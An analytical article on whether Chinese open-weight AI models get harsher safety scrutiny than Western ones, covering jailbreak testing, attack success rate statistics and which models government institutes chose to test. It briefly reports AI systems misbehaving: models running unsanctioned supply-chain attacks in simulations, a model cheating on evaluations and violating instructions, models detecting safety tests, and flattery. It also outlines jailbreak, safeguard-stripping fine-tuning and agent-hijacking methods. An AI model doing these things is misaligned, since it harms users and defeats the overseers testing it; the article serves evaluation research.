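# Do Chinese open-weight AI models face stricter safety scrutiny than Western ones?

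## Open-weight models, jailbreak tests and the charge of a double standard

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model answers. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a licensed host. The best-known American models are closed, while China's leading developers regularly release their weights. Since January 2025, when the Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek released its R1 model, government institutes, security companies and academics have tested how easily Chinese models can be misused. Many of them concluded that these models are easier to misuse than Western ones. Critics of these findings say that Western open-weight models do as badly and attract less blame, while others say that Chinese developers have had too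 little scrutiny.

Newspapers often loosely call these models "open source". Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline. They add that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. The framework comes partly from Z.ai, a Chinese developer whose own models testers have attacked.

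The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to a particular task, pay only for the computing and rely on a base model that no supplier can change. Chinese open-weight models are in high demand. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report that they made up seven of the ten most-used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

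### The developers

Four Chinese developers recur in the tests. They are DeepSeek, the technology and e-commerce group Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi) and Z.ai (GLM), which grew out of Tsinghua University. The Western developers are Meta (Llama), the French company Mistral, OpenAI (gpt-oss), Google (Gemma), Microsoft (Phi) and Nvidia (Nemotron). DeepSeek and Mistral name their models after themselves. The two groups are linked, since many Chinese labs began by building on Llama, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI).

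OpenAI and Google also sell closed models, the GPT series and Gemini. A tester who compares DeepSeek with "an OpenAI model" may mean gpt-oss, which anyone can download, or a GPT model protected by the company's own defences. Much of the dispute depends on which of the two the tester chose.

### Refusals, filters and what a download leaves behind

After initial training on an enormous body of text, a language model will continue almost anything a user gives it, including bomb recipes. Developers therefore add refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes one version, which taught gpt-oss to refuse a wide range of requests, including those for illicit advice, and to resist jailbreaks.

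In these tests, a harmful request openly asks for help with something dangerous or illegal. A jailbreak words or stages a request so that the model gives help it would otherwise refuse. The well-known "Do Anything Now" prompt, for example, instructs the model to ignore its safety training. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that when the testing outfit Neo Research tried this prompt, by then three years old, on three Chinese models, it worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max or Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Testers usually summarize such trials as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack got a response that the judge scored as harmful, so a lower rate is safer.

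Refusal training is a model-level safeguard, built into the model's weights. It works when, for example, someone asks plainly how to build a pipe bomb and the model declines to help. System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans that a service adds around the model. If a disguised version of the same question gets past the refusal on a company's website, a separate program can detect the instructions in the answer and block them before they reach the screen, and the company can then close the account.

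A provider's filters, monitoring and bans depend on its control of the server, so they don't carry over when someone downloads the weights. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Z.ai can guard the GLM service it hosts, but those protections vanish once a user runs GLM on private hardware. The same limit applies to American models. OpenAI warns in its model card that companies building on gpt-oss will in some contexts need extra safeguards to replicate the "system-level protections" of its own products. A developer can package a filter with the weights, and in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider this well worth doing, but anyone who has the weights can easily switch the filter off.

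A third party that hosts an open-weight model can also put filters back. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted by Semafor, argues that safety depends on who "owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. She was discussing fears of data flowing to China, but the same reasoning applies to filters. A Chinese model on a carefully run American host may have better system-level protection than an American model on a hobbyist's laptop.

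A downloaded model keeps its refusal training, but whoever holds the weights can change them. One method is fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples. A literature survey in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists teams that undid the safety training of Llama 2 this way for very little money, and another that weakened refusals even with harmless training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work that helps explain why so little effort is enough. Fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over capabilities that remain intact underneath, so an attacker only has to remove the wrapper. Another method, abliteration, finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and suppresses it.

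People modify open-weight models from every country to remove their safeguards. Both Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), which compares open-weight models, and the model card for gpt-oss treat malicious fine-tuning as a general hazard of open release. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security firm 10a Labs, examined thousands of modified models from the download site Hugging Face and found that more than half derived from Western models and somewhat over a third from Chinese ones. The Chinese share has risen steeply since early 2024, mostly because of Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to how widely people use Qwen and found no sign that modifiers sought out Chinese models because they were Chinese.

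Safeguards on closed models can fail too. In *Illusory Safety* (2025), Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at the safety organisation FAR.AI fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the companies' own paid services and got them to comply with most harmful requests. But a company that controls access to its model can respond to problems after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025 after finding that an update had made it excessively flattering. OpenAI cannot do the same for copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded.

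A safety test that compares a Chinese open-weight model with an American closed one varies both country and openness, and one would expect a gap from openness alone.

### Three claims inside one charge

The charge of a double standard comes from several sources. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, who makes uncensored models himself, criticized a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, for omitting Llama and Mistral. *Dividing AI into 'virtuous' West, 'sinister' others risky algorithm* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, listed recent security incidents involving American models and argued that scrutiny of AI "should not be discriminatory". Both writers have a stake in the issue, which is a reason to make the charge precise enough to check, but not a reason to dismiss it. The charge contains at least three claims, about selection,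 measurement and reporting, and any of them could be true while the others are false.

The selection claim is that testers pick Chinese models more often. Counting published tests isn't enough to settle it, because models that are widely used or lead their field deserve more tests. The claim would hold if testers examined Qwen or DeepSeek far more often than Western open-weight models with similar reach, but not if the frequency of testing followed downloads and performance regardless of country. Nationality was plainly the basis for selection in at least one case. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan requires federal testing of frontier AI from China, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. But when the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that fights antisemitism, looked for weak guardrails in open models, it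 included the American models gpt-oss, Gemma-3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.

The measurement claim is that testers compare Chinese models with rivals that are harder to jailbreak, or attack them under worse settings. In principle, this is the easiest claim to resolve. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions from attack success rates rest on "apples-to-oranges" comparisons, a criticism of the whole field rather than of tests of Chinese models in particular. To compare two models fairly, testers should use the same requests, attacks, number of attempts and judge, with the same safeguards around each model. The decisive experiment is to run identical attacks on Llama, Mistral or gpt-oss. If the gap closes, the original test measured something other than carelessness by Chinese developers, and if it stays as wide, the complaint about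 baselines fails.

Testers have a reasonable defence for leaving the filters on when they test closed models and using none when they test open ones. Someone who wants to misuse a closed model has to get past its filters, while someone who downloads an open one does not. The comparison may therefore reflect real conditions, and it shows which product is easier to abuse today. It does not show which developer did better refusal training, though people who read only the headline will often take it that way.

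The reporting claim is that journalists and officials describe the same result more harshly when the model is Chinese. Early in the affair, flyingpenguin's blog post *DeepSeek Jailbreaks and Power as Geopolitical Gaming* accused the coverage of spinning a "China bad" narrative. A single hostile article can't settle the claim, since the result behind it may have been bad. The useful evidence is how testers and the press described a Chinese and a Western model with nearly equal scores, ideally from one test. Systematically harsher words for the Chinese model across such pairs would confirm the claim. Similar words for both models would refute it, as would finding that the harshest language went to the largest gaps regardless of origin.

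### The rival explanation

Chinese models may also get worse verdicts because they behave worse. An article in Just Security that took this view proposed one testing standard for every model, open or closed, American or foreign, and predicted that on present evidence "no Chinese model would come close" to passing.

China Media Project found in DeepSeek's own technical papers that the company's models had a jailbreak rate up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" around its service had dealt with the problem, but China Media Project got past it on DeepSeek's website in about five minutes. The system is also separate from the model's weights, so it would do nothing for people who run the weights themselves.

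Disclosure records offer weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026 and could match published safety results to only 31, nine of which had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested in private, and the figure means little without the same count for Western releases. A comparison of similarly capable models is more informative. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks to see how dangerous it could become. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released their models within weeks without presenting comparable evaluations, although it also faults OpenAI for judging its own release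 with no outside oversight.

"Chinese models" may be the wrong category, however. Neo Research's jailbreak produced different results for DeepSeek than for Qwen and Kimi, and DeepSeek's own figures grouped Alibaba's model with the American ones. Western developers differ at least as much. Meta put Llama through two stages of safety tuning, whereas Mistral said its Mistral-7B Instruct model "does not have any moderation mechanism", according to *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025). Even Hartford grants that DeepSeek was easier to jailbreak than heavily safety-tuned American models, which he attributes to DeepSeek spending less on safety training. If he is right, the cause is a developer's budget and priorities, and nationality matters only to the extent that it correlates with them.

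A real gap and an exaggerated one can exist together, and simple subtraction shows how. Take some invented figures. A tester records an attack success rate of 60% for a Chinese open-weight model and 10% for an American closed model behind its filters, and the headline is a gap of 50 points. The same attacks on an American open-weight model then succeed 45% of the time. The headline gap now splits in two:

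(Chinese open − American closed) = (Chinese open − American open) + (American open − American closed)

50 = 15 + 35

Thirty-five of the fifty points separate an American open model from an American closed one, so they involve no Chinese developer. The other fifteen separate two open models, and that difference remains even though the headline figure was inflated. With other figures, the gap between the open models could be zero or negative, and the rival explanation would fail for that pair. The gap could also account for nearly all fifty points, which would leave the critics little to complain about here.

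Murphy and colleagues found a similarly mixed result within weeks of R1's release. R1 seemed "somewhat less robust" to jailbreak prompts than the closed models they tested. But fine-tuning removed the guardrails from both a smaller model in the R1 family and its closed American rivals, and the researchers stressed that the weakness was "not unique to R1".

The choice of which models to test can mislead people even when every score is correct. If testers ran the same fair test on ten Chinese models and two Western ones, and all twelve were equally poor at refusing harmful requests, the public would hear about five Chinese failures for every Western one.

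## Which models get tested, by whom and how often

There is no register of AI safety tests, so checking the selection claim means going through the testers one at a time. This section starts with CAISI because its instructions name China.

### CAISI's mandate and its reports

According to CAISI, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs it to "publish evaluations of frontier models from the PRC" (China). Some of its other tasks apply to both countries, such as assessing what American and "adversary" systems can do. But NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the centre's new name, tells it to look for security vulnerabilities, hidden backdoors and malign foreign influence only in adversaries' systems. CAISI is also supposed to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation and secure US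 dominance of international standards. Its choice of models was not designed to be neutral, though its scores may still be right.

By August 2026 CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models. The fifth, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), was a joint report with UK AISI. The table separates tests of safeguards from everything else. Agent hijacking, which appears in two rows, means using hidden instructions in material an AI agent reads to make it work for an attacker.

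| Published | Model | Publisher | Other subjects | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | CAISI | Capability, cost, adoption, censorship | Jailbreaks and agent hijacking |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI | Capability, adoption, censorship | Not tested |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Capability, cost | Not tested |
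| 17 July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Capability | Jailbreaks, agent hijacking, refusal of biology questions, help with cyberattacks |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | Cyber capability | One finding, noted during the capability tests |

Only two of the five reports were meant to measure how well a model resists misuse. The report on the most capable DeepSeek model of spring 2026 covered its skills and price, and CAISI checked Kimi K2 Thinking for Communist Party talking points but not for willingness to help a criminal. A sixth report, published on 17 September 2026, covered the cyber capabilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

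CAISI seems to choose which models to test by capability. It called Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro the most capable Chinese models it had seen, and GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model from any country. Popularity does not explain the choices. By CAISI's count, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads a month after release as OpenAI's gpt-oss had at the same age. Yet Kimi got a report, in which gpt-oss appeared only as a reference model. Alibaba's widely used Qwen has no report either, though one Qwen model appears in the censorship results for Kimi. Based on downloads alone, gpt-oss had the better claim to a report, and the critics are right that CAISI had instructions to publish on Kimi and not on gpt-oss.

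A tester with no such instructions can still end up with Chinese models. When UK AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones in July 2026, it picked GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two that were candidates to lead open-weight cyber capability when they came out. If the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, testers who choose by capability will pick them, and would need a different rule, such as most downloaded or most used by businesses, to include Llama, Mistral or gpt-oss.

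CAISI has also been slow to publish its reports, though the delay has shrunk. Its report on DeepSeek's R1 came out more than eight months after the model's release in January 2025. The gap was five weeks for Kimi K2 Thinking, a month for GLM-5.2 and a week for Kimi K3. CAISI published the Kimi K3 findings four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

### American models are tested mostly in private

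CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, and its British counterpart tested two American models before their release, an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results in November and December 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI in June 2025. NIST's news list for the centre has since included reports on Chinese models, but no comparable report on an American one up to December 2026. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Kimi K2 Thinking report.

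Governments have published the least about Western open-weight models, the ones critics want compared with DeepSeek and Qwen. In 2025, CAISI ran gpt-oss through some of the same tests as DeepSeek, using it as a reference. Neither CAISI's list nor the British institute's blog has a report devoted to gpt-oss, Llama, Gemma or Mistral.

American closed models also undergo testing. CAISI has voluntary agreements with developers, and in the Kimi K3 assessment it ran American closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. Britain has similar arrangements. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes how the institute tests leading systems before and after deployment, then works with the companies to strengthen their safeguards.

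The public sees only part of this work. At the end of 2025, UK AISI said its technical team had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models. By then, the titles and summaries on its blog had named five of them, all made by OpenAI or Anthropic. Earlier, when Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reviewed the record, only the tests of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been published. The institute has also published jailbreak results without naming the models, as China Media Project has noted.

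Private testing gives American companies an advantage that has little to do with how safe their models are. OpenAI or Anthropic can receive a list of weaknesses, fix some of them and release a better model, while Z.ai learns about its weaknesses from a press release. One practical reason for public warnings is that they are among the few useful things left to do once people have downloaded a model. But people can also download gpt-oss and Llama, and the institutes have published no such warnings about them.

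Test results for Chinese models have also been kept secret at times. A former State Department official recalls that the American institute tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, and that the Commerce Department then held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do.

### The charge that China gets "a free pass"

That recollection comes from *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 article in Just Security that makes the opposite complaint to Hartford's and China Daily's. It argues that much of the international AI policy community has scrutinised American models "while giving China a free pass". The writer is evidently Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS carries the article on its own site, and the writer mentions a recent CNAS report and a past job leading AI diplomacy at the State Department.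 Remler's *Red Lines* (2026) is such a report and contains the same phrase. Remler openly wants the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers, and a public record of Chinese failures would help to justify that.

The main evidence for the charge is UK AISI's testing record. Remler writes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to get a standalone assessment from the institute, which has operated since 2023, and that its publications covered only American systems until 2026. The institute's blog largely supports this. Five posts between November 2024 and spring 2026 announced tests of named models, covering Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, three later Claude models examined together for misaligned behaviour, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Chinese models first appear on the blog in July 2026.

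Two details weaken the claim. It depends on the word "standalone", because UK AISI published its results for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro shortly before the Kimi K3 assessment. The institute had also already been testing open-weight models released between January and September 2025, without publishing the results at the time. Chinese developers may therefore have escaped publicity more than testing in 2025, but the institute does not name the models in those internal tests, so outsiders cannot be sure.

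Nationality also explains the British record poorly. Every model in those five posts came from Anthropic or OpenAI. Moonshot and DeepSeek had no named reports, but neither did most Western developers, including Meta, xAI, Mistral and Google, even though the institute had a partnership with Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind.

Early testing also focused on American models because they were the strongest. Since UK AISI started measuring in 2023, it has found that the most cyber-capable models are closed, with open-weight models six to ten months behind through most of 2025. An institute with limited staff, worried about what AI might soon make possible, would naturally test the strongest models first. Remler rejects this approach in *Red Lines*. He argues for measuring risk by what a Chinese system can already do, because a model that can run an autonomous hacking campaign is dangerous whether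 or not an American model does it better. This is the strongest part of his case, and it holds for any downloadable model. By the same argument, somebody should be testing the abilities and safeguards of Mistral's models even if they trail the leaders.

The charge is stronger against the companies that host Chinese models for American customers. According to Just Security, Microsoft is the only major provider to have said publicly that it tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, before offering it. Amazon and Google have made no such claim. Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including Chinese open-weight models, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and leaves risk and safety evaluation to the customer.

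Remler's article leaves out how much attention American models still attract. UK AISI has published unflattering results about American models and named their makers. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A month later it published an inquiry into why Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had attempted such an attack during one of its tests.

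### What developers publish about their own models

Remler also claims that American developers evaluate their models rigorously and publish extensive documentation, while Chinese developers "do neither". American companies usually release a system card or model card with a major model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, describing tests for dangerous abilities and resistance to misuse. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for very few Chinese releases. This supports Remler's contrast, but "neither" is an overstatement because a few Chinese releases do have published results.

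DeepSeek published its own unflattering jailbreak rate in its technical papers, which suggests that it is willing to discuss safety. Z.ai's record changed within one summer. It published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and did not answer TechCrunch's questions, according to The Next Web. Two months later, it announced that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no other Chinese lab that had previously given safety as its public reason for such a delay, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

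The delay did not produce strong protection. Z.ai said that it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training carries over when someone downloads the weights. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it again compared an open-weight model with closed models that had their defences on.

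Meta and Mistral would also be the fairer comparison with Chinese labs on disclosure, though the evidence shows a difference between the two companies more than a Western pattern. Meta has described how it tuned Llama for safety. Mistral acknowledged that Mistral-7B Instruct had no moderation mechanism, but that doesn't show how well the model resists attack. DeepSeek disclosed more than Mistral on this point, because it published a jailbreak rate. Mistral has since released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Customers can put such a filter in front of any model, but it doesn't replace published test results for Mistral's own models. Without a Western count to compare with the one by SemiAnalysis, the fair conclusion is that Meta has probably told the public more than the typical Chinese lab and that Mistral may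 not have.

Chinese developers also face scrutiny at home that Western critics seldom mention. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that a company must file a model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet the regulator's standards before legally launching the model to the public. American developers don't have to pass a test of this kind to launch a chatbot at home. But a model can pass the Chinese test and still explain how to make a weapon. Graham Webster of Stanford observes that the rules aim at political content and social stability more than at catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. They require generated content to "reflect socialist core values" and not to subvert state power.

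China also has testing closer to the Western kind. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and has updated it regularly with the help of an industry alliance, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI. In July 2025 the academy tested 15 models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families. It kept most of the results anonymous, much as the British institute has done.

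### Testers who cover both sides

Some non-profit testers with no national mandate evaluate both Chinese and American models and publish unfavorable results about both. FAR.AI tested models from DeepSeek and American companies in early 2025, and later attacked two closed American models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. According to The Next Web, it found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that work across many different harmful requests. SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 alongside models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

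Researchers at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory made the broadest comparison. They tested about 20 models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama, Claude, Gemini and several from OpenAI, and wrote an assessment of roughly 100 pages. Import AI, a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, summarized it in 2025. Unlike CAISI's reports, the assessment included a Western open-weight family, Meta's Llama, alongside Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones.

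The researchers mostly measured dangerous abilities. They tested hacking with four sets of security questions, nine scenarios built on real software vulnerabilities and two that required getting past a web firewall. Models managed simple attacks such as SQL injection, where an attacker enters database commands into a web form, but did worse on attacks that needed more reasoning or interaction. None could complete an attack from start to finish. That finding is now out of date, since by July 2026 four publicly released closed models had each completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at least once. In biology, the leading models beat human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

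Import AI's summary groups the models by capability rather than country. More capable models posed greater security risks, and models trained to reason at length were generally more capable and less safe. Clark was struck that Chinese scientists had studied the same dangers as Western labs and reached similar results. The study is relevant to the selection claim mainly as a precedent, because a Chinese laboratory ran the same tests on Chinese and Western models and published the results. It is less relevant to the dispute over jailbreaks, because what a model can do is a separate question from how easily users can persuade it to do it.

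### Autumn 2026

By the autumn, the charge that Chinese models get a free pass had become hard to sustain for at least one of them, GLM-5.3. It came out on 14 August, and four outside assessments, all concerned with hacking, followed within eleven weeks. CAISI and Anthropic had both published theirs by the end of September. The security firm Irregular then tested the model and found successful multistage attacks and, in separate evaluations, violations of instructions, according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026). On 30 October Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation that put the model's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026), from the news site 日本時事新聞.

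American politicians, meanwhile, were still sorting models by origin. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees called the spread of Chinese open-weight models among American companies a security risk, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, and proposed barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure while building up American open models. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes instead testing every model for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, whatever its country of origin, and making market access depend on the result. That rule would also cover American open-weight models. The White House's voluntary review of frontier models reportedly leaves out all open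 models.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). All of them except Anthropic have released open-weight models, counting the older Grok models from xAI, which SpaceX owns. The agreement doesn't include Mistral or any Chinese developer.

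## How an attack success rate is measured: the January 2025 test of DeepSeek R1

In January 2025, shortly after DeepSeek released R1, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested the model with an automated jailbreak on 50 harmful requests. The jailbreak succeeded on all 50. Cisco, which sells AI security products, published the result on its blog, and news outlets soon reported it. The assessment cost less than $50.

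In a test like this, the attack success rate depends on the tester's choice of harmful requests, attack used to disguise them, number of attempts per request, model settings and judge.

### The results

Cisco's text gives a figure only for R1 and shows the other five models' results in a chart. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* reports rates between 26% and 96% for those five. The 95% Wilson interval in the table is a standard estimate of how far a rate measured on 50 requests may be from the rate on a much larger set of similar requests.

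| Model | Type | Requests jailbroken, of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Chinese, open-weight | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | American, open-weight | 48 | 96% | 87–99% |
| GPT-4o | American, closed | 43 | 86% | 74–93% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | American, closed | 32 | 64% | 50–76% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | American, closed | 18 | 36% | 24–50% |
| o1-preview | American, closed | 13 | 26% | 16–40% |

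In its summary, Cisco says that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models, which showed "at least partial resistance". This is a fair description of o1-preview, which blocked 37 of the 50 requests. It is also literally true of Llama, which blocked two, but that contrast is not stark. Cisco also contrasts R1 with frontier models "such as o1" that block a majority of attacks, but only two of the five other models tested, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so. One reader pointed out under the post that Llama and GPT-4o "don't fare much better".

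Llama is the most relevant comparison for the charge of a double standard, because it is the only other model in the test that anyone can download. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one between R1 and Llama if the two were equally easy to jailbreak. The attack failed on two of the 100 requests across both models, both times on Llama. If the failures fell at random, then wherever the first one landed, 49 of the remaining 99 requests would belong to the same model, so the chance of both landing on one model is 49/99, a p-value of about 0.5. A paired test, which is more suitable if both models faced the same 50 requests, also gives 0.5. Cisco would have needed roughly 150 requests per model for a four-point gap to pass the usual 5% threshold.

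The gaps between R1 and the closed models are larger than chance would explain, with a p-value of about 0.01 for GPT-4o and far below one in a billion for o1-preview. In this test, R1 was easier to jailbreak than any of the American closed models, but its difference from the American open-weight model could have been due to chance.

### When two rates can be compared

The arithmetic above accounts only for chance in which 50 requests were drawn. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that other errors matter more, and set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the two rates estimate the same kind of quantity. In their analogy, a medical trial that compares three-year survival under the old treatment with two-year survival under the new one is unfair, and enrolling more patients would not fix it. The second, measurement validity, requires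 that the test measure what it is supposed to measure.

Comparing two models in a jailbreak test therefore requires the same definition of harm and the same rate of judging errors for both, as well as the same requests, attacks, attempts and safeguards. The same judge may still make more mistakes on one model because it misreads that model's style of answering more often.

### The requests

Cisco took its requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 510 harmful "behaviors" (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024). The 400 text-only behaviors consist of 200 plain requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material and 100 requests that come with a supporting document. The subjects range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and misinformation.

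The HarmBench team based its definition of harm on the usage policies of four American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. It used GPT-4 to summarize the policies, then wrote requests that most reasonable people would not want a public model to fulfil. The policies' American origin makes little difference for requests about nerve agents but can matter for those about copyright. DeepSeek ran its own HarmBench test of R1 and reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the model without its filter scored 35 out of 100 for safety, against 72.7 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek attributed much of the gap to requests involving intellectual property, giving the example that R1 would write out the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song.

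That excuse probably doesn't apply to the Cisco test. Cisco says its 50 requests covered six of HarmBench's seven subject categories, and the same team's companion paper used 50 of the plain requests, which don't include the copyright set.

Other request sets have worse problems. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks and found that some asked for ordinary information about dating apps or how adult websites charge their customers. A model that answered these helpfully got a worse safety score. The researchers also judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities.

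### The attack and the number of attempts

Cisco's post doesn't name the attack or give the number of attempts. Those details are probably in a paper the same team released days later, Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*. Cisco (2025) said in its February threat roundup that the paper expands on the post. The paper's scores for Llama, GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude also match those in the post.

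The method uses language models to attack other language models. One model writes several disguised versions of a harmful request. Another explains why some versions came closer to working, and a third uses that explanation to revise the instructions for the next round. The team measures closeness by how likely the target is to begin its answer by agreeing to help. It couldn't read that probability from closed models, so it developed the prompts against three open-weight substitutes and then sent all of them to the real target. Fifteen rounds of 16 prompts make 240 attempts per request, and the attack counts as successful if any one of them works.

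This differs from the formula in HarmBench, which for a given harmful behavior y is

ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here xᵢ is one of N attack prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to it, and c is the judge's verdict, 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other. This is the share of attack prompts that work. Cisco's figure is the share of requests on which at least one prompt worked:

ASR = (requests with at least one success) ÷ (all requests)

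Both go by the same name, although the second can be far higher than the first. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose that one attempt succeeds 20% of the time on model A and 5% of the time on model B:

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 4.0 |
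| 10 | 89% | 40% | 2.2 |
| 30 | 99.9% | 79% | 1.3 |
| 240 | about 100% | about 100% | 1.0 |

By the thirtieth attempt, a fourfold gap has nearly closed, though neither model has changed. Real attempts aren't independent, and a model may never comply with some requests, so actual rates rise more slowly than this, but they do rise. Sabbaghi and colleagues succeeded on 34% to 56% of requests, depending on the substitute model, when they sent Llama 3.1 405B only the most promising prompt for each request, and on 84% to 96% when they sent all the prompts.

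Scoring the models after 240 attempts weakens both Cisco's conclusion and the critics' reply to it. The score measures whether a persistent attacker eventually gets through, but gives little indication of how soon. R1 and Llama both finished near the maximum, so their scores would not reveal a real difference in how easily they give way. Against a less persistent attacker, R1 might have done much worse than Llama, or about as badly. Limited time and resources kept the team from running the single-prompt version of the attack, or any rival attack, on R1.

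Comparisons can be badly wrong when testers give the two sides different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison of two jailbreak methods that reported an 89% success rate for one and 31% for the other. The first had 392 answers per request to choose from, and the second had one. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, 50 times each with the randomness turned up, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of them. The best sophisticated jailbreak in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though a somewhat different judge scored the answers.

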